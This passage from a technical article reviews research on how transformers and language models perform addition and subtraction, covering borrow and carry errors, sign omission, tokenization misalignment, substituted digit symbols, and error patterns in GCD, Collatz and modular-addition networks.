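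If the leftmost column needs a borrow, there is nothing to borrow from, so the answer is negative. The network therefore prepares two candidate digits for each column, top minus bottom and bottom minus top, adding 10 if the result is negative. The sign determines which of them it uses. For 427 − 823, the values are:

| Column | Digits | Borrow alone | Borrow after combining | Top minus bottom | Bottom minus top |
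|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7, 3 | No | No | 4 | 6 |
| Tens | 2, 2 | Uncertain | No | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4, 8 | Yes | Yes | 6 | 4 |

The hundreds column needs a borrow, so the answer is negative and the network uses the last column of the table. It must then compute the borrows for 823 − 427, which Quirke and colleagues list as a separate sub-task. Here the ones column does need a borrow, which passes through the tens, so the digits 4, 0 and 6 become 3, 9 and 6.

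The early networks failed on long borrow chains, did worse when the answer was negative, and wrote −000000 instead of +000000 when the two numbers were identical. Quirke and colleagues added more negative answers to the training data by increasing digits of the second number. They also raised the share of identical pairs from 0.0001% to 0.6% of six-digit problems.

The minus-zero fault would barely affect the score on an ordinary accuracy test. A million random six-digit problems include about one that subtracts a number from itself, so a network that always got the sign of zero wrong could easily meet the standard of fewer than ten errors per million.

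Only two of the seven networks trained on subtraction alone met that standard. The results depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two six-digit networks with the same design and amount of training made 2 and 3,889 errors per million, and two eight-digit networks made 1 and 487. Networks with this design can therefore subtract accurately, but training doesn't reliably produce ones that do. The addition networks were much less sensitive to the seed.

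Long borrow chains alone probably don't explain the failures. The five-digit subtraction network got 0.37% of problems wrong. If it could follow a borrow through one column of equal digits but not two, it would fail on about 1.35% of random problems, and if it could manage two but not three, it would fail on about 0.09%. Sorting the errors by chain length or sign would show what went wrong, but Quirke and colleagues don't do this.

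### What the two operations share

Networks that learned both operations were usually worse at subtraction. One ten-digit network made 2 errors per million in addition and 295 per million in subtraction.

Quirke and colleagues started some of these networks with weights from a trained addition network. One new network used 48 of the transferred components. It used 88% of them for addition, 83% for subtraction with positive answers and 60% for subtraction with negative answers. Components that had computed the last digit of a column sum now also computed both candidate digits for subtraction, and components for carries also handled borrows. Networks that learned both operations from scratch shared components in the same way.

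However, the shared parts represent carries and borrows differently. In one six-digit network, the borrow signals for positive and negative answers lie along nearly the same direction in the internal activity, while the carry signal lies along a very different one. A network could therefore lose the borrow signal without losing the carry signal.

Interventions also showed how the network passes borrow information to the answer digits. When Quirke and colleagues disabled everything except the components they had identified, the six-digit network kept about 50% of its original accuracy on positive answers and 37% on negative ones. Restoring about ten attention heads brought both to at least 94%. Copying the activity of a group of these heads from a problem with a different borrow always changed the answer digit, but copying the activity of a single head had almost no effect. In an eight-digit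 network, one head accounted for most of the effect. These results come from one network of each size.

Some early components also predict the sign from the first digit of the first number, since a number that starts with 8 or 9 is probably the larger one. This should help on random problems, but it gives the wrong sign for problems like 8642 − 9315.

### Missing minus signs in language models

*Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter et al., 2025) tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025. Most did far better at addition than at subtraction. Qwen3-8B got almost 100% of additions right but only about 57% of subtractions, and OLMo-2-32B got over 99% of additions right but about 56% of subtractions.

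The difference comes from problems where a < b, which have negative answers. These made up half of the subtraction problems, and most of the models got nearly all the others right. Writing the problem as −b + a instead of a − b didn't change the results, so the difficulty lies in producing a negative answer.

The table shows the percentage of problems with negative answers that each model got right, with and without counting the sign. The first four columns of results are for pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text. The last column is for versions trained further to follow instructions, which were given no worked examples and scored with the sign counted.

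| Model | No examples | No examples, sign ignored | Five examples | Five examples, sign ignored | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 25% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3% | 34% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8% | 34% | 31% | 88% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 49% | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 4% | 96% | 19% | 99% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 14% | 97% | 5% | 95% | 88% |
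| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 37% | 5% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64% | 72% | 55% | 91% | 100% |

Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right number but leave out the minus sign. This clearly describes the OLMo-2 models. But when the prompt has no worked examples, a missing sign accounts for only about a third of Qwen3-8B's errors and a quarter of Gemma-2-9B's. The prompts may explain many of the other errors. Gemma-2-9B also added single digits poorly in this study, although it did very well on three-digit sums in Baeumel and colleagues' tests. When the prompt includes five worked examples, nearly all of Gemma-2-9B's wrong subtraction answers differ from the correct one only in the sign.

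The models may represent the sign internally even when they don't write it. Probes trained on the final layer of three models could tell positive from negative results at least 99% of the time. But a probe can succeed if the activations show which number is larger, even if the model doesn't use that information to subtract. A probe could also memorize the 90 one-digit problems with unequal numbers, although the probes did equally well on longer numbers. A better test would be to change the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether a minus sign appears.

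Instruction tuning brought most models close to 100%. But the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens, enough to work through the problem before answering, while the pretrained models could write only 20. Some of the improvement could come from writing out steps rather than from better direct answers.

### What these results say about borrowing

The main test used only numbers that each model's tokenizer encodes as a single token. For Qwen3 and Gemma-2, these are the digits from 0 to 9, so none of their problems with positive answers required a borrow. For Llama-3 and OLMo-2, the numbers went up to 999, and about two thirds of the problems with positive answers required at least one borrow.

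Llama-3-70B got nearly all of its positive-answer problems right. A model that never borrowed would get only about 33%, so this result rules out that algorithm. It doesn't show that the model follows borrow chains, because the adjacent-column rule would fail on only about 4% of these problems. That rule borrows only when the top digit in the column to the right is smaller than the bottom one, so it fails when the tens digits are equal and the ones column needs a borrow.

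On problems with negative answers, OLMo-2 got the right number 96% or 97% of the time if the sign is ignored. If it took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, it would get the right number only when no borrow was needed, or about 33% of the time. It therefore seems to subtract the smaller number as a whole from the larger.

Jobanputra and colleagues also tested longer numbers and found that accuracy fell and that the models still did worse when the answer was negative. They don't sort the errors by borrow, so the results can't show whether longer borrow chains caused the fall.

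### A small test set

The following problems tell apart the main borrowing faults. The last column covers the fault in which a pupil changes a 0 to 9 without borrowing from the next digit to the left.

| Type | Problem | Correct | Never borrows | Adjacent column | Smaller digit from larger | Stops after changing 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrow | 8647 − 4325 | 4322 | 4322 | 4322 | 4322 | 4322 |
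| One borrow | 8642 − 4328 | 4314 | 4324 | 4314 | 4326 | 4314 |
| Chain through equal digits | 8642 − 4648 | 3994 | 4004 | 4094 | 4006 | 3994 |
| Equal digits, no borrow | 8648 − 4642 | 4006 | 4006 | 4006 | 4006 | 4006 |
| Chain through zeros | 8002 − 4648 | 3354 | 4464 | 3354 | 4646 | 3454 |

Chains of zeros and chains of equal digits test different things. Zeros are hard for a pupil because there is nothing to take 1 from. The adjacent-column rule still gets 8002 − 4648 right, because a 0 above a larger digit needs a borrow whatever happens to its right. The rule fails on chains of equal digits, but a pupil who has trouble only with zeros can work through them one column at a time.

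A model with one digit of lookahead would guess whether to borrow when the two digits immediately to the right are equal. It should therefore get the first digit wrong about half the time on both 8642 − 4648 and 8648 − 4642, even though the second problem has no borrows.

Noisy rounding could also cause errors on 8642 − 4648, because 642 is only just smaller than 648. The problem 8695 − 4701 is a useful comparison because it has the same answer and its last three digits also differ by 6, but its hundreds digits, 6 and 7, are enough to determine the borrow. If we extend noisy rounding to subtraction with noise of 0.05, it predicts first-digit errors on about 45% of problems of each kind. One-digit lookahead predicts these errors on half of the problems like the first and none of those like the second.

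Reversing the chain problem gives 4648 − 8642 = −3994. An answer of 3994 is missing only the minus sign. An answer of 4006 suggests taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and 6006 suggests a borrow from beyond the left end of the number. An answer of −4094 has the right sign but misses a borrow. One-digit problems can't distinguish these errors, since a model could answer 3 − 8 with 5 either by dropping the minus sign or by taking the smaller digit from the larger.

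## Changing digit positions, number format and symbols

A model can handle carries correctly and still get a sum wrong because it misreads a digit or puts it in the wrong column. One way to check for this is to change a single digit of a problem and see which digits of the answer change.

### Changing one digit

If we raise the first number's tens digit by one, 4472 + 3315 = 7787 becomes 4482 + 3315 = 7797. Neither problem has a carry, so only the tens digit of the answer should change. A model that still answers 7787 has probably not used the new digit. If a model shifted the first number one place to the left, its answer would change from 48035 to 48135, which differs in the hundreds digit instead. The position of the changed digit in the answer therefore shows which column the model put the new digit in.

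This pair also tests carrying a little, because the tens digits now sum to 9. The one-digit lookahead rule would give 7797 or 7897 with equal probability, and noisy rounding with noise of 0.05 would give 7897 about 27% of the time. Changing 4442 + 3315 = 7757 to 4452 + 3315 = 7767 is a cleaner test of reading, because no column comes close to a carry.

The opposite case is 4472 + 3527 = 7999, where raising the units digit of either number by one gives 8000 and changes every digit of the answer.

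| Procedure | 4472 + 3527 | 4473 + 3527 | Digits that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7999 | 8000 | All four |
| No carry | 7999 | 7990 | Ones |
| Adjacent column | 7999 | 7900 | Tens and ones |
| Two columns | 7999 | 7000 | Hundreds, tens and ones |
| One-digit lookahead | 7999, 7099, 8999 or 8099 | 7900, 7000, 8900 or 8000 | Tens and ones; the others are guesses |
| Misses the new digit | 7999 | 7999 | None |
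| Shifts the first number one place left | 48247 | 48257 | Tens |

For the first four procedures, the number of digits that change shows how far the carry travelled. Under the lookahead rule, the first digit is 8 half the time both before and after the change, so testing for it requires many such pairs. Noisy rounding gives almost the same rates, 49% before and 50% after. The test can therefore distinguish an exact procedure from these two, but not these two from each other.

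A model might also favour 8000 because it is a round number. Appending two digits to each number avoids this. For example, 447231 + 352745 is 799976, and 447331 + 352745 is 800076.

### Numbers shifted by one token

Misalignment was the most common fault that Bie and colleagues identified in models from 2024 and 2025, apart from close carry errors. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006, so their test counts any answer that starts with 567900 as misaligned. They compare only the first six digits because models tend to make further mistakes in later digits.

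A match suggests that the model added correctly but in the wrong columns. This evidence gets weaker as the shift gets larger, because the first digits of a shifted sum come from only one of the numbers. With a shift of three places, about three of the six matching digits involve addition. With a shift of six or more, possibly none do, so a model that began by copying the first number and then went wrong would count as misaligned. Bie and colleagues exclude only answers identical to one of the two numbers.

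The typical shifts are small, though, and differ between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B usually shift a number by one place, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shift it by three. The first three models appear to tokenize numbers one digit at a time and the other two appear to use three-digit groups, so the typical shift is one token for all five. Bie and colleagues inferred Claude's grouping from Anthropic's token counter, which adds one token for every three digits.

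GPT-5, whose errors are mostly misalignments, also uses three-digit tokens, and it is more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 123456 becomes 123 and 456, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The leftover digit changes the place value of every token before it, so 123 counts thousands in the six-digit number but tens of thousands in the seven-digit one. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rise and fall with a period of three digits, while those of the models with single-digit tokens do not.

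But the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may therefore make alignment easier, perhaps because a 60-digit number takes 20 tokens instead of 60, although leftover tokens may undo part of the benefit. The models came from different developers and differ in much more than their tokenizers, so the comparison can't show whether token length caused the difference in errors.

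A separate problem arises when the answer is longer than the numbers being added. The sum 567890 + 678901 is 1246791, which a left-to-right tokenizer splits into 124, 679 and 1. None of these groups covers the same columns as a group in the question. The fourth-digit errors that Singh and Strouse found in 2024 occurred on problems like this. GPT-4's accuracy improved when they used separators that grouped digits from the right, as in 1,246,791.

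This mismatch alone can't explain GPT-5's pattern. About 60% of the random sums Bie and colleagues used have an answer one digit longer than the numbers being added, regardless of how long those numbers are, so the mismatch is just as common when their length is a multiple of three. Sorting GPT-5's answers by both the length of the numbers and whether the answer has an extra digit would show how much each problem contributes.

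### A small network that fails in stages

Adding leading zeros to a number shifts its digits' positions without changing its value. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, used this to study why very small transformers trained on two-digit sums failed on three-digit ones. The main network had one layer, read one character at a time, and trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056.

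These sums include all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so a network that had learned a general rule for columns could add three-digit numbers. Shintani instead found four successive problems and trained networks on extra examples aimed at each. In the last three stages, a control network received the same amount of extra training on other examples.

| Problem | Test example | Control or original network | After targeted training |
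|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 049 + 007 = 0056 | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Hundreds digit acts as a carry flag | 241 + 320 = 0561 | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Joining the upper and lower digits | 241 + 320 = 0561 | 31.0% | 54.1% |
| Tens digit | 782 + 289 = 1071 | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The original network got 92% of two-digit sums right but almost none of the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number. A sum in the longer layout takes twelve characters instead of nine, so the last digits of the answer fall at positions that did not occur in training. Other ways of encoding position helped the network predict individual characters but not whole answers. Only training on both layouts greatly improved accuracy on the padded sums, to 44.3%, and accuracy in the two-digit layout then fell to 59%. This stage had no control with the same amount of extra data. The extra examples were also the same padded sums that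 the test draws on, so the improvement doesn't show that the network had learned to handle new layouts.

After this training, networks still failed on sums with nonzero hundreds digits. On 241 + 320, they strongly favored 0 in the hundreds place over the correct 5, treating that digit as a carry flag that shows only whether the tens column produced a carry. Both numbers in every training problem are below 100, so the hundreds digit of the answer is always just the carry. A rule that adds the hundreds digits and a rule that ignores them therefore both fit all the training examples, and only a problem with nonzero hundreds digits can separate them.

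Adding examples that targeted this mistake reversed the preference, but repeating the same amount of old examples as a control did not. The top two digits of the answer were then right on 69% of problems like 241 + 320, compared with 0.1% for the control. The whole answer was right only 3.3% of the time, because the lower digits were usually wrong.

Shintani next took networks that no longer had the carry-flag problem and compared four kinds of extra training. Training on only the upper digits barely helped. Training on only the lower digits raised accuracy from 31.0% to 39.6%, and training on the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised it to 54.1%. The ranking was the same in a larger, two-layer network. The most successful examples may also be the closest to complete three-digit sums, which would make their advantage less surprising.

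When the larger network still made errors but got the upper digits right, at least 95% of those errors were in the tens digit alone. The tens digit was too low on average when the tens column produced no carry, and too high when it did. Shintani calls this a carry-conditioned error. Training aimed at it beat the control in nine of ten runs on the hardest problems.

The direction of these errors is weaker evidence than it seems. The correct tens digit averages about 6 when the column doesn't produce a carry and about 3 when it does. A network that wrote a random wrong digit would therefore be, on average, about 1.8 too low without a carry and 1.9 too high with one. The control network was about 2.1 too low and 1.3 too high on the corresponding tests, so its errors may have little to do with carrying.

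These effects were measured in tiny networks, and their sizes may not carry over to language models. But a score of zero on three-digit sums had at least two causes here, and the first appeared even when the numbers themselves hadn't changed.

### New symbols for the digits

If a model has learned the rule for addition, it should still be able to add when other symbols stand for the digits. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7, using ten sets of symbols and numbers of up to 20 digits. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

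| Model | Right with ordinary digits | Right with new symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.6% | 2.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns and haven't learned the rule. Results from further training partly support this conclusion. After training on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B got 97% of those right but none of the sums in new symbols. After training on sums in new symbols, it got 31% of those right but none of the ordinary ones. If the model had a single rule it could apply to any symbols, we would expect at least some of the improvement to transfer.

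The models may have scored poorly because they couldn't read the numbers. Two ten-digit numbers contain 20 symbols, so a model that translates each symbol correctly 90% of the time would read both numbers without a mistake only 12% of the time. Even if it then added perfectly, its score would be similar to those in the table.

Results from models that write out their reasoning give some support to this reply. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning training scored 45.5% for adding the digits in each column when the problem used ordinary digits, and 39.6% when it used symbols. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.4% and 0.1%. The drop was 5.9 percentage points for the reasoning version and 20.3 for the ordinary one, perhaps because the reasoning version can translate the symbols before it starts to add. Another language model, Phi-4, did the scoring, so the exact values are uncertain.

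*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with new symbols. Each prompt included a key to the symbols, and the numbers had only three to five digits. The five sums stayed the same throughout, and only the symbols changed. In one condition, the words "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. The table shows how often four models from 2024 and early 2025 gave the correct sum, with 50 answers in most conditions and 100 where the symbols formed a request.

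 The 100 divide equally between requests for a longer text and questions with a one-word answer.

| What the symbols looked like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

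Unfamiliar symbols alone don't prevent GPT-4o from adding, since it got 94% right with nonsense letters in De Leeuw and colleagues' test. It got only 9.6% right with new symbols in Yan and colleagues' test, but the shorter numbers in De Leeuw's test probably account for much of the difference. The sums there never changed, so harder arithmetic can't explain the falling scores. GPT-4o attempted the sum every time, even when the symbols spelled a question, and the meaning of the words seems to have disrupted its translation of the symbols or its calculation. De Leeuw and colleagues instead take the falling scores as evidence that the models don't really reason.

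### Swapping the two numbers

Yan and colleagues also looked for sums that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other, which they take as evidence that it doesn't really grasp addition. Qwen2.5-7B did this on 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or about 15%, by the looser of their two criteria. But the model got 83% of sums right overall, so if its errors in the two orders were unrelated, it would get the first order right and the second wrong about 14% of the time (0.83 × 0.17). The count therefore adds little information beyond the error rate.

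A stricter criterion requires the same outcome in all ten attempts at a problem. Under it, Llama-3.3-70B still gave 1,771 inconsistent pairs, or 3.5%. These errors evidently depend on how the problem is written rather than on random variation between attempts.

The exact, no-carry and adjacent-column rules use only the sum of each column, so they give the same answer whichever number comes first. The lookahead rule and noisy rounding could give different answers if the order affects the guess or the noise. In that case, the pairs whose answers differ should mostly contain a column that sums to 9 or a potential close to a whole number. If such pairs are just as common on problems without difficult carries, errors in reading or aligning the digits are a more likely cause.

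Transformers can learn to ignore the order of an operation's inputs. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) trained models on modular addition and kept some orderings out of the training data. They report that the models generalized to the missing orderings. They also included an invented operation whose results were random but the same for every ordering, so a model couldn't succeed by calculating.

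### Digits, words and code

Changing the format can also affect accuracy, even when the digits stay the same. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations in ordinary notation, as word problems and as Python code. Llama-3-8B (2024) got 75% of multiplications right in ordinary notation, 65% in words and 97% in code.

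They then looked for neurons like those Nikankin and colleagues had described, which respond to features such as a number's range or remainder. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Keeping only these shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the model's performance on addition, and disabling them damaged it badly. Disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

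Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state.

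The result doesn't show why the circuit was in the wrong state. The copied neurons help select the final answer, so their activity from a correct run already contains much of the information about it. If the model had misread 57 as 75 in the word problem, the same transfer could still correct the answer. Naganna and colleagues left the attention heads and earlier layers unchanged, and a reading error could arise in either. All three formats also use ordinary numbers, so the study doesn't test whether the same neurons would respond to new symbols.

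Reading the symbols and adding the numbers may be easier to separate by layer. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025, a different researcher named Yan) used probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Early layers contained information about the layout of the problem, while column sums and carries became detectable only in the middle layers. Running the same probes on problems in new symbols could show whether the correct column sums appear. If they do, the model has read the symbols and any error comes later.

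### Controls for reading and alignment

Simpler tasks with the same numbers can separate these causes using only the model's answers. Copying 4473 requires reading its digits but not aligning them with another number's. Writing the larger digit in each column of 4473 and 3527, which gives 4577, requires reading and alignment but no carrying.

| Task | Carrying is at fault | Alignment is at fault | Reading digits is at fault |
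|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one number | Correct | Correct | Errors |
| Write the larger digit in each column | Correct | Errors | Errors |
| Add numbers with no carries | Correct | Errors | Errors |
| Add with commas grouping digits from the right | Errors remain | Errors should fall | Hard to predict |

The copying test should use numbers as long as those in the sums, since a model that copies four-digit numbers perfectly may still make position errors with forty-digit numbers.

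Commas fix the token boundaries, so groups in the question and answer cover the same columns. Putting a space between digits has a similar effect in models that normally group digits in threes. But spaces also add tokens, which give the model more computation, so better accuracy with spaces doesn't prove that alignment was the problem. Adding the same number of tokens before the sum instead would help check this.

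Zero padding can test whether leftover digits cause GPT-5's errors. Two zeros in front of each 40-digit number make 42 digits, which fill 14 tokens exactly. Three zeros make 43 digits and leave one over. If leftover digits cause the errors, accuracy should be higher with two zeros than with three. Comparing the padded numbers only with the original 40-digit ones would be less reliable, because leading zeros are unusual and an unfamiliar layout can itself cause errors, as it did in Shintani's network.

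When a test uses new symbols for the digits, the experimenter can ask the model to write the numbers in ordinary digits before adding them, and then score the translation and the addition separately. Suppose the symbols stand for 4473 + 3527, and the model translates them as 4478 + 3527 and answers 8005. The answer is wrong, but it is the correct sum of the numbers the model wrote, including the carry through two columns.

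## When errors identify a mechanism and when they do not

Wrong answers are most useful for identifying a network's method when there are many of them and each one follows a rule. Two studies of small transformers come close to meeting these conditions, although neither is about addition.

### Errors that follow rules

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million. The GCD is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 45 and 60 is 15. A network that read the numbers as decimal digits answered 5 for nearly every pair with a GCD of 15. It answered 1 when the GCD was 7, and 4 when the GCD was 36.

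Three rules account for almost all the answers:

- The network gives the same answer to every pair with the same GCD.
- It gets a GCD right only if that GCD is on a short list of products of the primes that divide the number base.
- Otherwise, it gives the largest number on the list that divides the correct GCD.

The prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, so the last few digits of a decimal number show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5 or 25. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits, so the network fails to detect it. The table shows the answers the rules predict in three bases.

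| Correct GCD | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 36 |

This pattern is strong evidence against Euclid's algorithm, the standard method of repeated division, because we would not expect a faulty version of it to fail on exactly these GCDs. The rules also predict the network's overall accuracy. In base 10, the GCDs on the list cover 84.3% of random pairs, and the network got 84.7% right.

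Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found similar order in a harder task. The Collatz sequence halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. Starting from 53, it rises once to 80, then halves four times, through 40, 20 and 10, to 5. Charton and Narayanan trained networks to map an odd number directly to the odd number at the end of such a run, so the correct answer for 53 is 5.

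One network was trained for each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. The base-27 network had learned to handle up to three halvings after one rise, up to two after two rises, and one after three or four rises. When a number needed more halvings, the network gave the result of applying the largest number of halvings it had learned for that many rises. For 53 it would therefore answer 10 instead of 5.

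We can check this account by counting. The combinations the base-27 network had learned cover 71.9% of odd numbers, and it got 71.4% right. Another 21.9% of odd numbers have a run of rises it could handle but too many halvings. In 21.6% of all cases, the network's answer was exactly 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two times the correct one.

In both studies, the wrong answers were numerous and specific. With numbers up to a trillion, a network is very unlikely to output exactly twice the correct answer by chance. Number theory also indicated which classes of problem to check for each error.

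The number base had a different effect in each study. In the GCD task, it determined which answers the network could get right. In the Collatz task, the networks learned the same classes in the same order in every base, because the numbers of rises and halvings depend on the last binary digits of the starting number. The base did affect how many classes a network learned and what errors it made. In base 26, wrong answers often missed an exact multiple by a small amount, usually 1, 13 (half of 26) or 169.

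Even these errors don't show how the networks work inside. Charton got similar GCD results from two older non-transformer architectures, so quite different networks can sort problems by the same rules. In the Collatz task, nobody knows how a network given a number in base 27 finds its last binary digits. Charton and Narayanan considered whether the network converts the number to binary, but when they trained networks on conversion alone, nearly all failed. That makes a full conversion unlikely, though a network might still compute the few binary digits it needs.

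The pattern in the errors can also depend on the training data. When Charton trained a base-10 network on data in which all GCDs from 1 to 100 were equally common, it still gave a single answer to pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7 or 9, but that answer kept changing during training. It was 1 at one checkpoint, split between 11 and 19 at the next, and 73 at the third. The network was still sorting the pairs into much the same classes, but its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%, so someone who tracked only accuracy would think it had lost its method.

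### Five ways to fail

Addition rarely offers errors this tidy. Identification can fail for five reasons, and better test problems can't fix all of them.

| Reason for failure | Can better test problems help? |
|---|---|
| The network makes no errors | No, if every candidate is exact |
| Several candidates predict the same errors | Yes, if they disagree on some other problem |
| The network uses different procedures for different problems | Yes, if the experimenter tests each kind separately |
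| A candidate has adjustable noise | Yes, if the experimenter fixes the noise beforehand |
| The tests cover only part of the possible range | Only within the range they cover |

### Networks that make no errors

Addition modulo 59 keeps only the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 3,481 such problems, few enough to test them all. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks that reached 100% accuracy on this task, and argue that the networks don't all use the same algorithm.

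Two of the algorithms place the numbers around a circle. *Clock* adds angles, just as an hour hand that starts at 10 and moves forward 3 hours arrives at 1. *Pizza* takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of 2 and 3, of 1 and 4, and of 11 and 6 all lie on one line through the centre, and all three pairs sum to 5. The network can therefore compute the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls.

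Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to opposite.

Before it answers, the network gives each possible answer c a score. For numbers a and b on a single circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

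Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59),

where k is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. Both formulas give the correct answer the highest score, but Pizza multiplies every score by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. The table shows the score of the correct answer for three problems that all give 1.

| Problem | Clock | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
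|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 + 40 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 15 + 45 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

With k = 1, Pizza scores the correct answer to 15 + 45 only slightly above the others, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. A second circle with k = 2 scores the correct answer well above the others on that problem. A network that combines several circles can therefore answer every problem correctly, in which case its answers won't distinguish it from a Clock network for any a and b.

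The scores a network gives to the correct answers can distinguish the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this score varies among problems with the same difference between the two inputs, then divided that by how much it varies among all problems. A ratio near 0 means that the score depends almost entirely on the difference, as in the Pizza algorithm. The ratio was 0.17 for a network whose attention they had fixed in advance and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

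They also used *gradients*, which measure how a small change in the network's code for each number would change a score. Pizza adds the two codes together, so the same small change to either has the same effect. Clock multiplies parts of one code by parts of the other, so the effects differ. On a scale where 100% means identical gradients, the network with fixed attention reached 99% and the one with ordinary attention 33%. An outsider can measure scores if the developer makes them available, but needs access to the weights to compute gradients.

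A network might also use an algorithm other than Clock or Pizza. Only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks in the main experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues haven't worked out how most of those networks add.

Researchers now dispute whether Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reanalyzed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by the circle each responds to and studied each group as a whole. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, the activity after attention formed a nearly flat disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm, and that Clock is possible in theory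 but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports one shared procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the groups together pick one.

This disagreement is partly about how much two procedures must differ to count as different algorithms. But the two networks differed greatly in their scores and gradients, and anyone who claims they share an algorithm has to explain why.

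Quirke and colleagues' 27 accurate addition networks carry out the same sub-tasks in different places. Even if perfect answers could reveal a network's algorithm, they would not reveal where it carries out each sub-task. Predicting the effect of disabling a particular head therefore requires examining each network separately.

### Different procedures with the same errors

In base 31, the GCD network answered 31 when both numbers were multiples of 31, and 1 otherwise. A network that always answered 1 would make almost the same mistakes and have nearly the same accuracy, about 61%, because both numbers are multiples of 31 in only about one random pair in 961. A single pair of multiples of 31, such as 62 and 93, would tell the two networks apart.

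Tests of addition may not identify the mechanism when they pool errors that could have different causes. An error of ten fits both a lost carry and a poor estimate of the answer's size, and close carry errors fit several explanations until someone sorts them by column sum and carry potential. In these cases, the candidate mechanisms give different answers to some problems, so the remedy is to find those problems and test the network on them.

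### A model that changes its procedure

A test that combines different kinds of problem assumes that the model solves them in the same way. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, argue that Gemma-2-2B does not. They tested it on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths.

Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and the model did better when the longer number came first. To see which attention heads mattered, they copied the output of one head at a time from one problem into another with a different answer, and measured how far this raised the probability of the first problem's answer. The important heads differed between three groups of problems:

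- Both numbers have the same length.
- One of the numbers has a single digit.
- The numbers have different lengths, and neither has a single digit.

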